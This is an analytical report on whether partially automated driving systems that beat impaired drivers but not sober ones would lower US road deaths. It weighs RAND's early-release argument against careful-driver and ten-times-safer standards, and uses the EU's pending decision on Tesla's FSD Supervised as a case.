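# Do driver-assistance systems that beat a poor driver but not a competent one reduce road deaths?

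## What these systems do and how their effect on deaths is counted

Driver-assistance systems do part of the driving or step in when the driver makes a mistake. They range from automatic braking just before a collision to software that steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while the person in the driver's seat watches. Most carmakers now sell at least some models with this software, and road-safety researchers disagree about whether it saves lives. The hardest case is a system that drives better than a drunk or distracted person but worse than a sober, attentive one. Such a system could lower or raise the number of road deaths, depending on who switches it on, what driving it replaces and how well people supervise it.

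### Who drives and who watches

Crash avoidance technology leaves the driving to the human. The standard example is automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras, radar or laser sensors to detect that the car is closing too fast on whatever is ahead. The system warns the driver and brakes if the driver does nothing. The driver has to watch the road throughout and resumes full control a moment after the system intervenes. Braking too late to prevent a crash can still reduce the damage, as Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. In 2013 the institute ran a Mercedes into the back of a stationary Chevrolet twice, once at 25 mph and once at 12 mph, the speed to which automatic braking would have slowed it. The faster crash did about $28,000 of damage and the slower one $5,700.

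Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously while it is switched on. The driver must still watch the road and stays responsible for the car. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, with a function that holds the car in the middle of its lane. Much of this technology works only on fast roads, but Tesla's FSD Supervised (since 2026 "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe) also handles city streets. Partial automation is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the standards body SAE International.

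A driverless system drives with no human supervising from the driver's seat. The best-known example is Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers only within defined areas of Phoenix, San Francisco and several other US cities. A few cars have systems that fall between partial automation and driverless operation. Mercedes-Benz has sold one, classed as Level 3, in the United States since the 2024 model year. It drives by itself in limited conditions, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals.

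The dispute about deaths is mainly about partial automation, because it takes over some of the driving from the person. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes emergency interventions from "driving automation" because they are momentary and don't change the driver's role. When an automatic braking system is not braking, the car is as safe as the person driving it. The system acts only when a crash already looks likely, so it has few opportunities to make matters worse. The obvious one is braking when there is no need.

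Partial automation replaces ordinary driving, which nearly always goes well. Americans drive about 90 million miles for each road death. The software makes its own errors on stretches of road where the human would probably have made none. It also changes the human's job from driving to watching, which people may do badly. Partial automation can therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them, and its effect is the number it prevents minus the number it causes.

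Driverless systems also replace ordinary driving, but they do not depend on a supervising driver, and the one with the best public record is better than a middling driver. Mueller cites a 2026 IIHS study in which Waymo's driverless cars had an injury-crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years.

A single car can carry several of these technologies. According to the current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy* (2021), crash avoidance features may be present at any level of automation. A car with BlueCruise also has automatic emergency braking, so a good safety record for that car does not show which of the two is responsible.

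### Road deaths in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, counts everyone who dies within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road, including people outside the vehicles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 36,640 deaths for 2025, down 6.7% from 39,254 in 2024. Americans drove about 3.32 trillion miles in 2025, so the fatality rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, the second lowest on record after 1.08 in 2014. These are projections, and the agency expects to revise them slightly in early 2027.

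Figures for 2026 cover only the first six months. In November, NHTSA estimated in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died in that period, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, at a rate of 1.02. The comparable 2025 figure is the first-half rate of 1.05, not the full-year rate of 1.10, because the second half of a year is usually deadlier. In 2025 the rate was 1.15 in both the third and fourth quarters.

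The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give a higher count of 18,460 deaths for the same six months of 2026, and a rate of 1.12. The Council, a nonprofit, checks its estimates against national mortality statistics rather than NHTSA's crash census. Either series would work for the calculations below if used consistently. This report uses NHTSA's rate of 1.10 for the last complete year.

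National fatality figures are a poor way to measure the effect of partial automation. The fatality rate rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and has since come back down. A swing that large would hide any plausible effect of a technology that is used in only a small part of all driving.

The latest breakdown by alcohol is for 2024. According to NHTSA's *State Alcohol-Impaired-Driving Estimates* (2026), 11,904 people, or 30% of road deaths that year, died in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of .08 grams per deciliter or more. That is the legal limit in every state except Utah, where it is lower. NHTSA counts these as alcohol-impaired-driving deaths whether or not alcohol caused the crash. The 30% is partly an estimate, because police and coroners supplied test results for only 36% of the drivers in fatal crashes. NHTSA estimates the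 rest with a statistical model whose most important input is the investigating officer's opinion about whether alcohol was involved. The share was 29% in 2015, so it changes slowly, and applying the 2024 share to the 2025 rate should add little error.

### The basic identity

To find out what a system does to the number of deaths, divide drivers into groups. For each group, take the miles that its members drive with the system on. Multiply those miles by the difference between the fatality rate with the system and the rate that the same people would have had on the same miles without it. Then add up the groups:

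ΔD = Σᵢ mᵢ × (sᵢ − hᵢ)

Here ΔD is the change in deaths and i is a group of drivers. For each group, mᵢ is the number of miles driven with the system on, in units of 100 million, sᵢ is the fatality rate with the system, and hᵢ is the rate without it. Miles driven with the system off are left out because nothing about them has changed.

This is bookkeeping that people on every side of the argument can accept, but the terms are hard to estimate. The rate with the system, sᵢ, describes the software and its supervising driver together, so it includes errors the driver failed to correct but not those the driver caught. Nobody observes the rate without the system, hᵢ, because those miles were driven with it on. An analyst has to estimate hᵢ from other driving, and the choice of that driving matters a great deal. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico,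 so the same software could look three times as dangerous in one place as in another.

If someone makes a trip only because they have the system, hᵢ is zero for those miles, so every death during the trip counts as an additional death.

### The reference rates

The identity requires separate rates for drunk and sober driving, which official statistics do not provide. NHTSA publishes an alcohol-impaired fatality rate, 0.36 for 2024, but it divides alcohol-related deaths by all miles driven. A rate for impaired driving would divide them by the miles impaired drivers drove, and no one keeps a running count of those miles.

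Suppose that impaired driving makes up 1% of miles and carries 30% of deaths. Out of the 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 0.33 then fall on one million impaired miles and 0.77 on the other 99 million. The two rates are

impaired: 0.30 × 1.10 / 0.01 = 33

sober: 0.70 × 1.10 / 0.99 = 0.78

The 1% is an assumption, but it is close to a published estimate. *How intoxicated are drivers in the United States?* (1999) estimated that drivers with a blood alcohol concentration of .10 or more covered one kilometre in every 120 in 1992–1993, or 0.8%. That figure is old and rests partly on crash odds from the early 1960s. According to the paper's abstract, the method also seems to overstate driving at high alcohol levels.

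Studies of relative risk offer another check on the assumed share of miles driven impaired, because that share determines how many times deadlier impaired driving is than sober driving. If the share is 1%, the ratio is about 42. Chihuri, Li and Chen (2017), in *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*, compared 1,944 drivers who had died in crashes with 7,719 who took part in a roadside survey at matching hours of the week. The odds of a fatal crash were about 61 times higher at a blood alcohol concentration of .08 or above than at zero. Only 1.8% of the surveyed drivers were at or over .08, even though most survey sessions fell on weekend nights, which suggests a smaller share across the whole week. The survey figure may be too low, because about three in ten of the drivers approached did not take part, and drunk drivers had an obvious reason to decline. Levitt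 and Porter (2001), in *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?*, used the mix of drivers in two-car fatal crashes to estimate that legally drunk drivers posed only 13 times the risk of sober ones. The studies measure slightly different things, but 13 to 61 is a reasonable range for the ratio.

| Impaired share of miles | Impaired rate | Sober rate | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | 47 | 0.78 | 61 |
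| 1% | 33 | 0.78 | 42 |
| 3% | 11 | 0.79 | 14 |

The rate for impaired drivers varies by a factor of four across the table, while the rate for sober drivers hardly changes. Sober drivers cover nearly all the miles whichever row is right, so dividing their deaths by 97% or 99% of total miles gives almost the same answer.

The sober rate is more sensitive to the other input, the share of deaths. Attributing all 30% to the impaired driver's miles is a simplification, because some of those crashes would have happened anyway and some involved a sober driver who was at fault. If the right share were 25%, the sober rate would be 0.83. "Sober" here covers everyone below .08, including people who are tired, speeding or looking at a phone, so a competent driver should have a rate below 0.78.

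### If the system replaced all driving

The hypothetical system has an assumed fatality rate of 1.0 when used with its human supervisor. This number is illustrative and does not describe any actual product. It is about 9% lower than the rate of 1.10 for average driving and more than a quarter higher than the rate of 0.78 for sober driving.

If that system had replaced every mile of US driving in 2025, the fatality rate would have been 1.0 instead of 1.10. Deaths would have fallen by about 9%, or some 3,300 people. The identity breaks that total into its parts (the changes in deaths come from unrounded rates):

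| Group | Miles (billions) | Rate without the system | Rate with the system | Change in deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impaired drivers | 33 | 33 | 1.0 | −10,600 |
| Sober drivers | 3,291 | 0.78 | 1.0 | +7,300 |
| All drivers | 3,324 | 1.10 | 1.0 | −3,300 |

The modest net reduction in deaths is the difference between two much larger numbers. The death rate for sober driving rises by only 0.22 per 100 million miles, but sober drivers cover so many miles that this adds thousands of deaths a year. The deaths prevented are all in 1% of the miles driven.

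The result holds only if every driver, which in these statistics includes truckers and motorcyclists, uses the system for every mile. The calculation also keeps the rate at 1.0 whoever is supervising, although a drunk supervisor presumably catches fewer of the software's errors than a sober one. Most importantly, the result depends on drunk drivers using the system. Partial automation works only when someone chooses to switch it on, and if sober drivers did so but drunk drivers did not, the 7,300 extra deaths would remain with nothing to offset them.

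## The case for allowing a system that beats the average driver

Supporters of allowing such a system compare it with the driving that happens without it. If a regulator holds it back, people still make the same trips, some of them drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Supporters therefore argue that the delay itself causes deaths. Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, argued in 2016 that "we can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect", as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) recounts.

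At the reference rates, each year of delay across all US driving results in about 3,300 more deaths. Supporters accept that the system will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. They judge it by total deaths, so they do not require it to match a careful driver as long as it lowers the total.

### The RAND model

The founding statement of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves published in 2017 at RAND, a US policy research organization. They compared three rules for releasing "highly automated vehicles" to consumers. The permissive rule allows sales once the vehicles are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the stricter rules require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

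Their model works year by year. The user first describes a future without the vehicles, by choosing how fast travel grows and how much safer or more dangerous ordinary cars become. That gives a number of deaths for each year. The user then adds the automated vehicles. According to Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the inputs at this stage are:

- when the vehicles arrive and how widely people adopt them
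- whether they lead people to travel more
- how safe they are at release and how that changes over time
- whether owners can upgrade vehicles they have already bought.

Deaths in each year are then the human-driven miles times the human fatality rate, plus the automated miles times the automated rate. The model subtracts this total from that year's deaths in the future without automated vehicles to get the lives saved, then adds up the results for all years. This is essentially the identity from the previous section, applied to one large group of drivers over several decades.

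Kalra and Groves compared early and later release of autonomous vehicles in 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them, and the long-term gain exceeded half a million lives in many. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the gain from allowing the vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting, at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

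RAND also published two worked examples. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

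These results are not a forecast, and Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict how fast the vehicles will spread or improve. The conclusion holds under many combinations of assumptions across 500 scenarios, but every scenario uses the same model structure. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and states that he had no influence on the work.

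### Where the saved lives come from

A rough reconstruction of the worked examples shows which assumptions matter most. It assumes that 37,000 people a year would die without the automated cars, adoption and safety both increase in a straight line, adoption stops rising at 80% of miles driven, and every automated car has the latest software.

| Scenario | Lives saved by 2070 |
| --- | --- |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2035 | 780,000 |
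| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% in 2040 | 760,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 90,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |

RAND's totals are higher, at least partly because its scenarios include growth in travel, but the proportions are similar. Nearly all of the benefit comes from having a large fleet already on the road when the cars become much safer, and hardly any from cars that are 10% safer than the average driver. If the cars never improved, releasing them in 2020 would save fewer lives than waiting 20 years for the nearly perfect ones.

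It therefore matters what causes the improvement. RAND attributes it to deployment, which exposes driving software to more roads, weather and unusual situations. In 2017 developers had only small test fleets with trained safety drivers, and selling cars to the public would multiply the miles and speed up the learning. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would cause few additional deaths if the software improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they considered this implausible.

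Waymo's record makes them look less implausible. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had opened its robotaxis to the public in 10 US cities by early 2026. Its injury-crash rate, as the previous section reported, was 81% below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo achieved this with a fleet that it runs itself and that covers a tiny fraction of American driving. Progress was not especially rapid, since the project began at Google in 2009. A low injury-crash rate also does not guarantee an equally low fatality rate. Still, a developer can evidently make very large safety gains without first selling a mediocre system to millions of people.

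This weakens the learning argument more than the case for early release. In the table, delaying near-perfection from 2035 to 2040 reduces the number of lives saved by only 20,000, because most of the gain comes from adoption starting earlier. RAND's conclusion can therefore hold without much of the claim about learning, provided the cars eventually improve and people keep buying them in the meantime.

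### Which assumptions hold for partial automation

RAND's model covers highly automated vehicles (SAE Level 3 or above). It excludes partial automation (Level 2), and some of its assumptions fit Level 2 systems badly.

The biggest difference between partial and full automation is the supervising driver. Groves cites the familiar argument that autonomous vehicles are never drunk, distracted or tired, but a partly automated car still has a person in charge who may be all three. Its fatality rate in use therefore depends partly on the weaknesses that the technology is supposed to remove. Musk says that Tesla's system makes travel safer for older drivers, but Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that those who need it most may be the least able to supervise it.

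The average driver is a reasonable baseline in the RAND model because the automated cars eventually take over 80% of all miles, which must include a good deal of drunk driving. Partial automation may not replace much drunk driving, and if mostly sober people switch it on, a system with a rate of 1.0 adds deaths. The early years of RAND's scenarios have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the buyers of a new and expensive car are unlikely to be a cross-section of drivers.

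The argument that systems improve through deployment applies better to driver assistance. A carmaker can collect data from customers' cars and send improved software back to them, and it may learn something about where the software fails each time a driver takes over. But older Teslas may not all get the same improvements, because the version of Tesla's system now under review in Europe runs on the company's fourth-generation computer, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Better software also may not reduce deaths proportionally if drivers respond by paying less attention.

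Supporters could go further and argue that miles driven with partial automation today help companies develop driverless systems, so some of the lives those systems save should count as a benefit of partial automation. If driverless systems arrive years earlier as a result, the lives saved could outweigh a fairly large number of deaths now. But the size of this benefit depends on how much sooner they arrive, and Waymo built its driverless system without selling partial automation to consumers.

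A lead of 9% over the average driver may not last, either. US road deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025. Another fall of that size, with no change in the miles driven, would lower the average rate to about 1.03 and leave the hypothetical system with almost no advantage. Kalra and Groves allow for changes in the safety of ordinary cars, but their early-release cars soon become far safer than ordinary cars despite those changes, whereas a system that stayed at 1.0 would not.

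### Backlash and lawsuits

Kalra also told RAND that early release could backfire, because a crash involving even a relatively safe autonomous vehicle might provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry and causes "the greatest loss of life over time". She therefore thought the best threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The full report likewise recommends considering a "middle ground". People who cite it in favor of immediate release tend to leave out that recommendation.

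The public does seem to want a large margin of safety. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey in which respondents expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven cars, so a system that is 10% safer would disappoint them.

The assumptions behind the table can also be used to estimate the harm from a backlash. Suppose the cars go on sale in 2020 and a scandal takes them off the road in 2025. By then they have saved about 2,600 lives, because there are few of them and their advantage is still small. If the scandal also delays nearly perfect cars from 2040 to 2045, about 120,000 more people die by 2070. So even a small chance of a backlash could outweigh the benefit of the first few years, if the backlash would delay the better technology.

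The best-known case suggests that the backlash after a crash can stay confined to one company. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after a human driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept expanding. This is a single case, though, and nobody knows how the public would react to a long series of deaths.

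When a partially automated car crashes, people blame the driver first. That may protect the technology from a backlash, but manufacturers are still sued. At Tesla's AI Day in September 2022, Musk argued that a company that believes its automation reduces deaths and injuries has a moral obligation to deploy it, even though the company will be sued and blamed. He said that people harmed by the automation, or their families, know what happened, while the people it saves don't know they were saved.

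Musk is right about this asymmetry, and it could discourage a company from selling a product that saves lives. But his argument is strongest for a system that prevents most deaths. If the hypothetical system replaced all US driving, about 33,000 people a year would still die, and at least 7,300 of them would have lived without it. Some of the resulting lawsuits would be over deaths the system caused.

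Lawsuits have not kept Tesla off the road so far either. In August 2025 a jury found the company partially liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older partial automation system, and ordered it to pay more than $200 million, according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025). In 2026 Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). During the same period, Tesla extended its more ambitious system, FSD Supervised, to Europe.

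### The European decision on FSD Supervised

The European Union is now deciding whether to allow FSD Supervised in all its member states. In the EU an authority must approve vehicles first, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. The system did not fully comply with international rules for driver assistance, so RDW used a procedure for new technology that requires an equivalent level of safety.

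RDW argued that using the system correctly "makes a positive contribution to road safety", which assumes that the driver keeps watching the road. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel, and a driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention temporarily loses access to the system. RDW originally described the system as safer than other driver-assistance systems because of this monitoring, but by June its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* called it "at least as safe".

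According to the June explanation, RDW compared test cars using FSD Supervised in Europe with the most recent Tesla models driven without it. Comparing Teslas with Teslas largely removes the effect of the car itself, including its crash avoidance technology. This is better than a comparison with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. Critics have found that weakness in Tesla's own statistics, according to The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026).

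The comparison does not remove the effect of the driver. Ordinary European owners could not yet use the system when Tesla collected the test data, so the people supervising those cars may have been more careful than later customers. RDW checked Tesla's data and statistical analysis and did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, but its explanation includes no crash rates for either group. RDW notes that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during the approval process.

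The distances are also too short to show much about deaths. The European data covered 1.8 million kilometers. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven another 24 million kilometers with no "relevant incidents", a term that RDW does not define. At the average US fatality rate, 24 million kilometers of driving would produce about 0.16 deaths. Even a system three times as deadly would probably have produced none. The record is more informative if "relevant incidents" includes every crash with an injury, since those are much more common than deaths. RDW now requires safety data from Tesla every month instead of every year, so the evidence should improve.

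In approving the system, RDW asked whether it was as safe as other assistance systems and as recent Teslas without it, which is not quite the average-driver standard. It also warned that the European and American versions are not comparable, so evidence about one cannot simply be applied to the other.

Other countries soon followed the Dutch. Finland recognized the approval in November, as Euronews reported in *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026), and Italy is the most populous country to have begun a rollout. Jakobi counts twelve EU states that have recognized it. Germany is not among them, but its transport minister supports EU-wide approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, opposes the approval in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road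 safety cliff edge* (2026).

The decision now lies with the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which the member states vote. It did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the European Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December 2026, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the system, the existing national approvals will lapse after six months.

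Tesla has made several concessions. It dropped the name Full Self-Driving in favor of Tesla Assisted Driving and tightened its monitoring of drivers. The system may now exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. France had been one of the most vocal critics, but on 4 December its transport minister announced that it would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads.

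## The case for requiring the standard of a careful, competent driver

Other road-safety advocates reject the average driver as a standard because the average includes illegal driving, such as drunk driving and speeding through towns. A regulator that approves a machine for matching the average accepts a death rate that includes the deaths this driving causes. At the reference rates, a machine held only to the average could kill about 40% more people per mile than sober drivers do.

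Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made this argument to Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). He pointed out that the US average includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and cars too old to have good crash avoidance technology. He wanted federal law to hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver in the same situation, and to make the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

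A duty of care applies to each crash separately. A motorist who runs a red light and hits someone cannot escape blame by pointing to the thousands of red lights they stopped at. Under British law, human drivers already commit the offense of careless driving if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Under the average-driver standard, a manufacturer could excuse an avoidable crash by pointing to crashes its cars had prevented elsewhere.

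The hypothetical system would fail the stricter standard, since it is more dangerous than even an ordinary sober driver.

### Caution before the danger appears

Koopman argues that careful driving depends heavily on what a driver does before there is anything to react to. One of his examples is a crash in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school.

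The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, described the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto a street where five cars were queued in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last car, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi, which was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries.

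Waymo defended the car's performance. The car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and the company's computer model indicated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Waymo calls this hypothetical driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is much harder to outperform than the average driver.

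Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that the model covers only what happens once the child is visible. It shows who would brake sooner, but not whether the car should already have been going more slowly. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver would expect a child to run out there, and would slow down or take another street. Koopman also told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

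A rough calculation supports him. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so the braking that slowed the robotaxi from 17 mph to 6 mph would have brought it to a stop from just under 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). The robotaxi had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet before the point of impact. If it had kept to 15 mph for another two seconds, it might not have hit her.

The crash is still not clear proof of carelessness. The car was traveling 8 mph below the limit, and some human drivers would surely have been going faster. Koopman wrote before the NTSB published that speed, and he contrasted a careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit". The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time.

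Waymo's record around school buses is harder to defend. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles in November 2026 over school bus safety violations. Waymo has said it is confident its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. If he is right, a company with an excellent average record can still perform badly in one of the places where children are most exposed.

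### Where the law uses the standard

Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, requires the government to draw up safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be as safe as, or safer than, "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make the roads safer overall. The first aim follows Koopman's standard, and the second is close to the one RAND's researchers favor.

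The UK Department for Transport published the principles as a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed in September. The department prefers the careful driver to the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. When a manufacturer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the draft requires data on people who are sober and attentive and obey traffic rules. The department decided against a numerical target because British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle has met one. Instead, it lists behaviors that officials can test before they authorize a vehicle, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

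The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted a similar standard on 24 June 2026. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The text quoted in the British consultation calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". Under proposed UN guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this is a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and no method is presumed better than others.

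An older UN rule, Regulation 157, shows how regulators can turn the phrase "competent and careful driver" into a test. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, and contains two mathematical models of such a driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains how these kinds of models work. Japanese experts built one of the regulation's two models from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Engineers then simulate situations such as another car cutting in or braking suddenly, at many speeds and distances, and record which collisions the model driver avoids. The results are a guide to which collisions the automated car should avoid.

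Wang and colleagues interpret "competent" as highly skilled and "careful" as aware of risks in time. Emergency-braking experiments measure skill much better than they measure foresight, so Koopman's criticism of Waymo's model partly applies here too.

None of these rules covers partial automation. The new UN rules begin at Level 3, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, and the British principles are for vehicles that drive without a human monitoring them. Partial automation is covered by UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on "driver control assistance systems". The driver remains responsible for the outcome when using these systems. The European Transport Safety Council's *UNECE talks could accelerate "Level 2++" driving in Europe* criticizes this arrangement when it is applied to hands-off driving.

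The law therefore holds the person supervising FSD Supervised, but not the software, to the standard of a careful driver. If the software makes a mistake and the driver fails to correct it, the driver may take the blame. Koopman calls this a "moral crumple zone" and wants regulators to cover partial automation as well.

The driver's continuing duty also weakens the case for the average-driver standard. A person over the alcohol limit breaks the law by driving, whether or not the car has partial automation. The hypothetical system therefore prevents the 10,600 deaths on drunk drivers' miles only if people use it illegally.

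### The ten-times rule

Some advocates think even the careful driver is too low a standard. Families for Safe Streets, a US organization founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic crashes, proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that comparing these vehicles with human drivers is like asking whether a new seat belt works as well as no seat belt. He would rather compare them with commercial aviation, which is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile. His long-term goal is vehicles 100 times safer than human drivers.

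The group calls its test the Gain & Guard Rule. According to *Safety First, Always*, a vehicle must pass both parts before full commercial deployment:

- **Gain:** its rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must be at least ten times lower than those of human drivers. This is an average over all the conditions in which the vehicle may operate, weighted by exposure.
- **Guard:** those rates must not be higher than the human rates in any single set of conditions, such as highways in daylight or city streets in rain.

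Suppose a vehicle is 20 times safer than humans on 99% of its miles and four times more dangerous on the other 1%, which are near schools. If the human crash rate is the same in both places, the vehicle's overall rate is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 4, or about 0.09 of the human rate. It is 11 times safer on average, so it passes the first part of the rule, but it fails the second.

The rule does not require a definition of a careful driver. It compares vehicles with human driving in general, but the margin is so large that the choice of human driver matters less. A tenfold reduction from 1.10 is 0.11, far below the sober rate of 0.78.

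Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes* and contributed to the framework, argues in *Ten Times Safer* (2026) that the threshold is realistic because Waymo has already reached it. The figures he cites only partly support this. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, which makes it about 17 times safer on that measure. But it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, which makes it between five and six times safer. Since the rule covers all injuries and crashes, Waymo appears to fall short.

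Miller also thinks the second part of the rule is hard to enforce. Deaths are so rare that, in a narrow set of conditions, no one could tell whether they were due to a dangerous system or to chance. He would use injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations instead. Passing a stopped school bus would then count against a vehicle even if no child was hurt.

### Who bears the risk

The case for a higher standard is also about fairness. The argument has four steps:

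1. A system can reduce total deaths while making some people less safe. The hypothetical system would do both if it replaced all driving.
2. Many of the people who gain are drunk drivers. The added risk falls on sober drivers, their passengers, and the pedestrians and cyclists around them.
3. The people who face more risk did not cause the drunk driving that the system replaces. A sober driver at least chooses to switch the system on, but a pedestrian has no say.
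4. It is unfair to put these people in more danger in order to protect others from the results of their own illegal conduct.

If all four steps hold, a fall in total deaths is not enough to justify the system.

A supporter of the system can reply that sober people are also the victims of drunk drivers. A cyclist who faces slightly more danger from sober drivers' cars faces much less from drunk drivers' cars. To see which effect is larger, suppose that 60% of the deaths on drunk drivers' miles are those of the drunk drivers themselves, which is roughly the proportion in US statistics on alcohol-related crashes. The earlier totals then divide as follows:

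| Who is affected | Change in deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Drunk drivers | −6,400 |
| Everyone else, on drunk drivers' miles | −4,200 |
| Everyone else, on sober drivers' miles | +7,300 |
| Everyone else, combined | +3,100 |
| Total | −3,300 |

The reply is therefore right that everyone other than the drunk drivers gains something from safer drunk driving, but wrong about the size of that gain, which is smaller than their loss from worse sober driving. On the same assumptions, they would break even if the system's fatality rate were about 0.91. That rate is worse than sober driving, so this version of the fairness argument does not require a system to match a careful driver.

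Pedestrians could still be worse off at 0.91 if the software drove well on highways but was bad at detecting people on foot. Manufacturers may have little commercial reason to prevent this. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has warned that buyers may want their own safety to come first, so competition may not produce the best result for everyone. Under the draft British principles, manufacturers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

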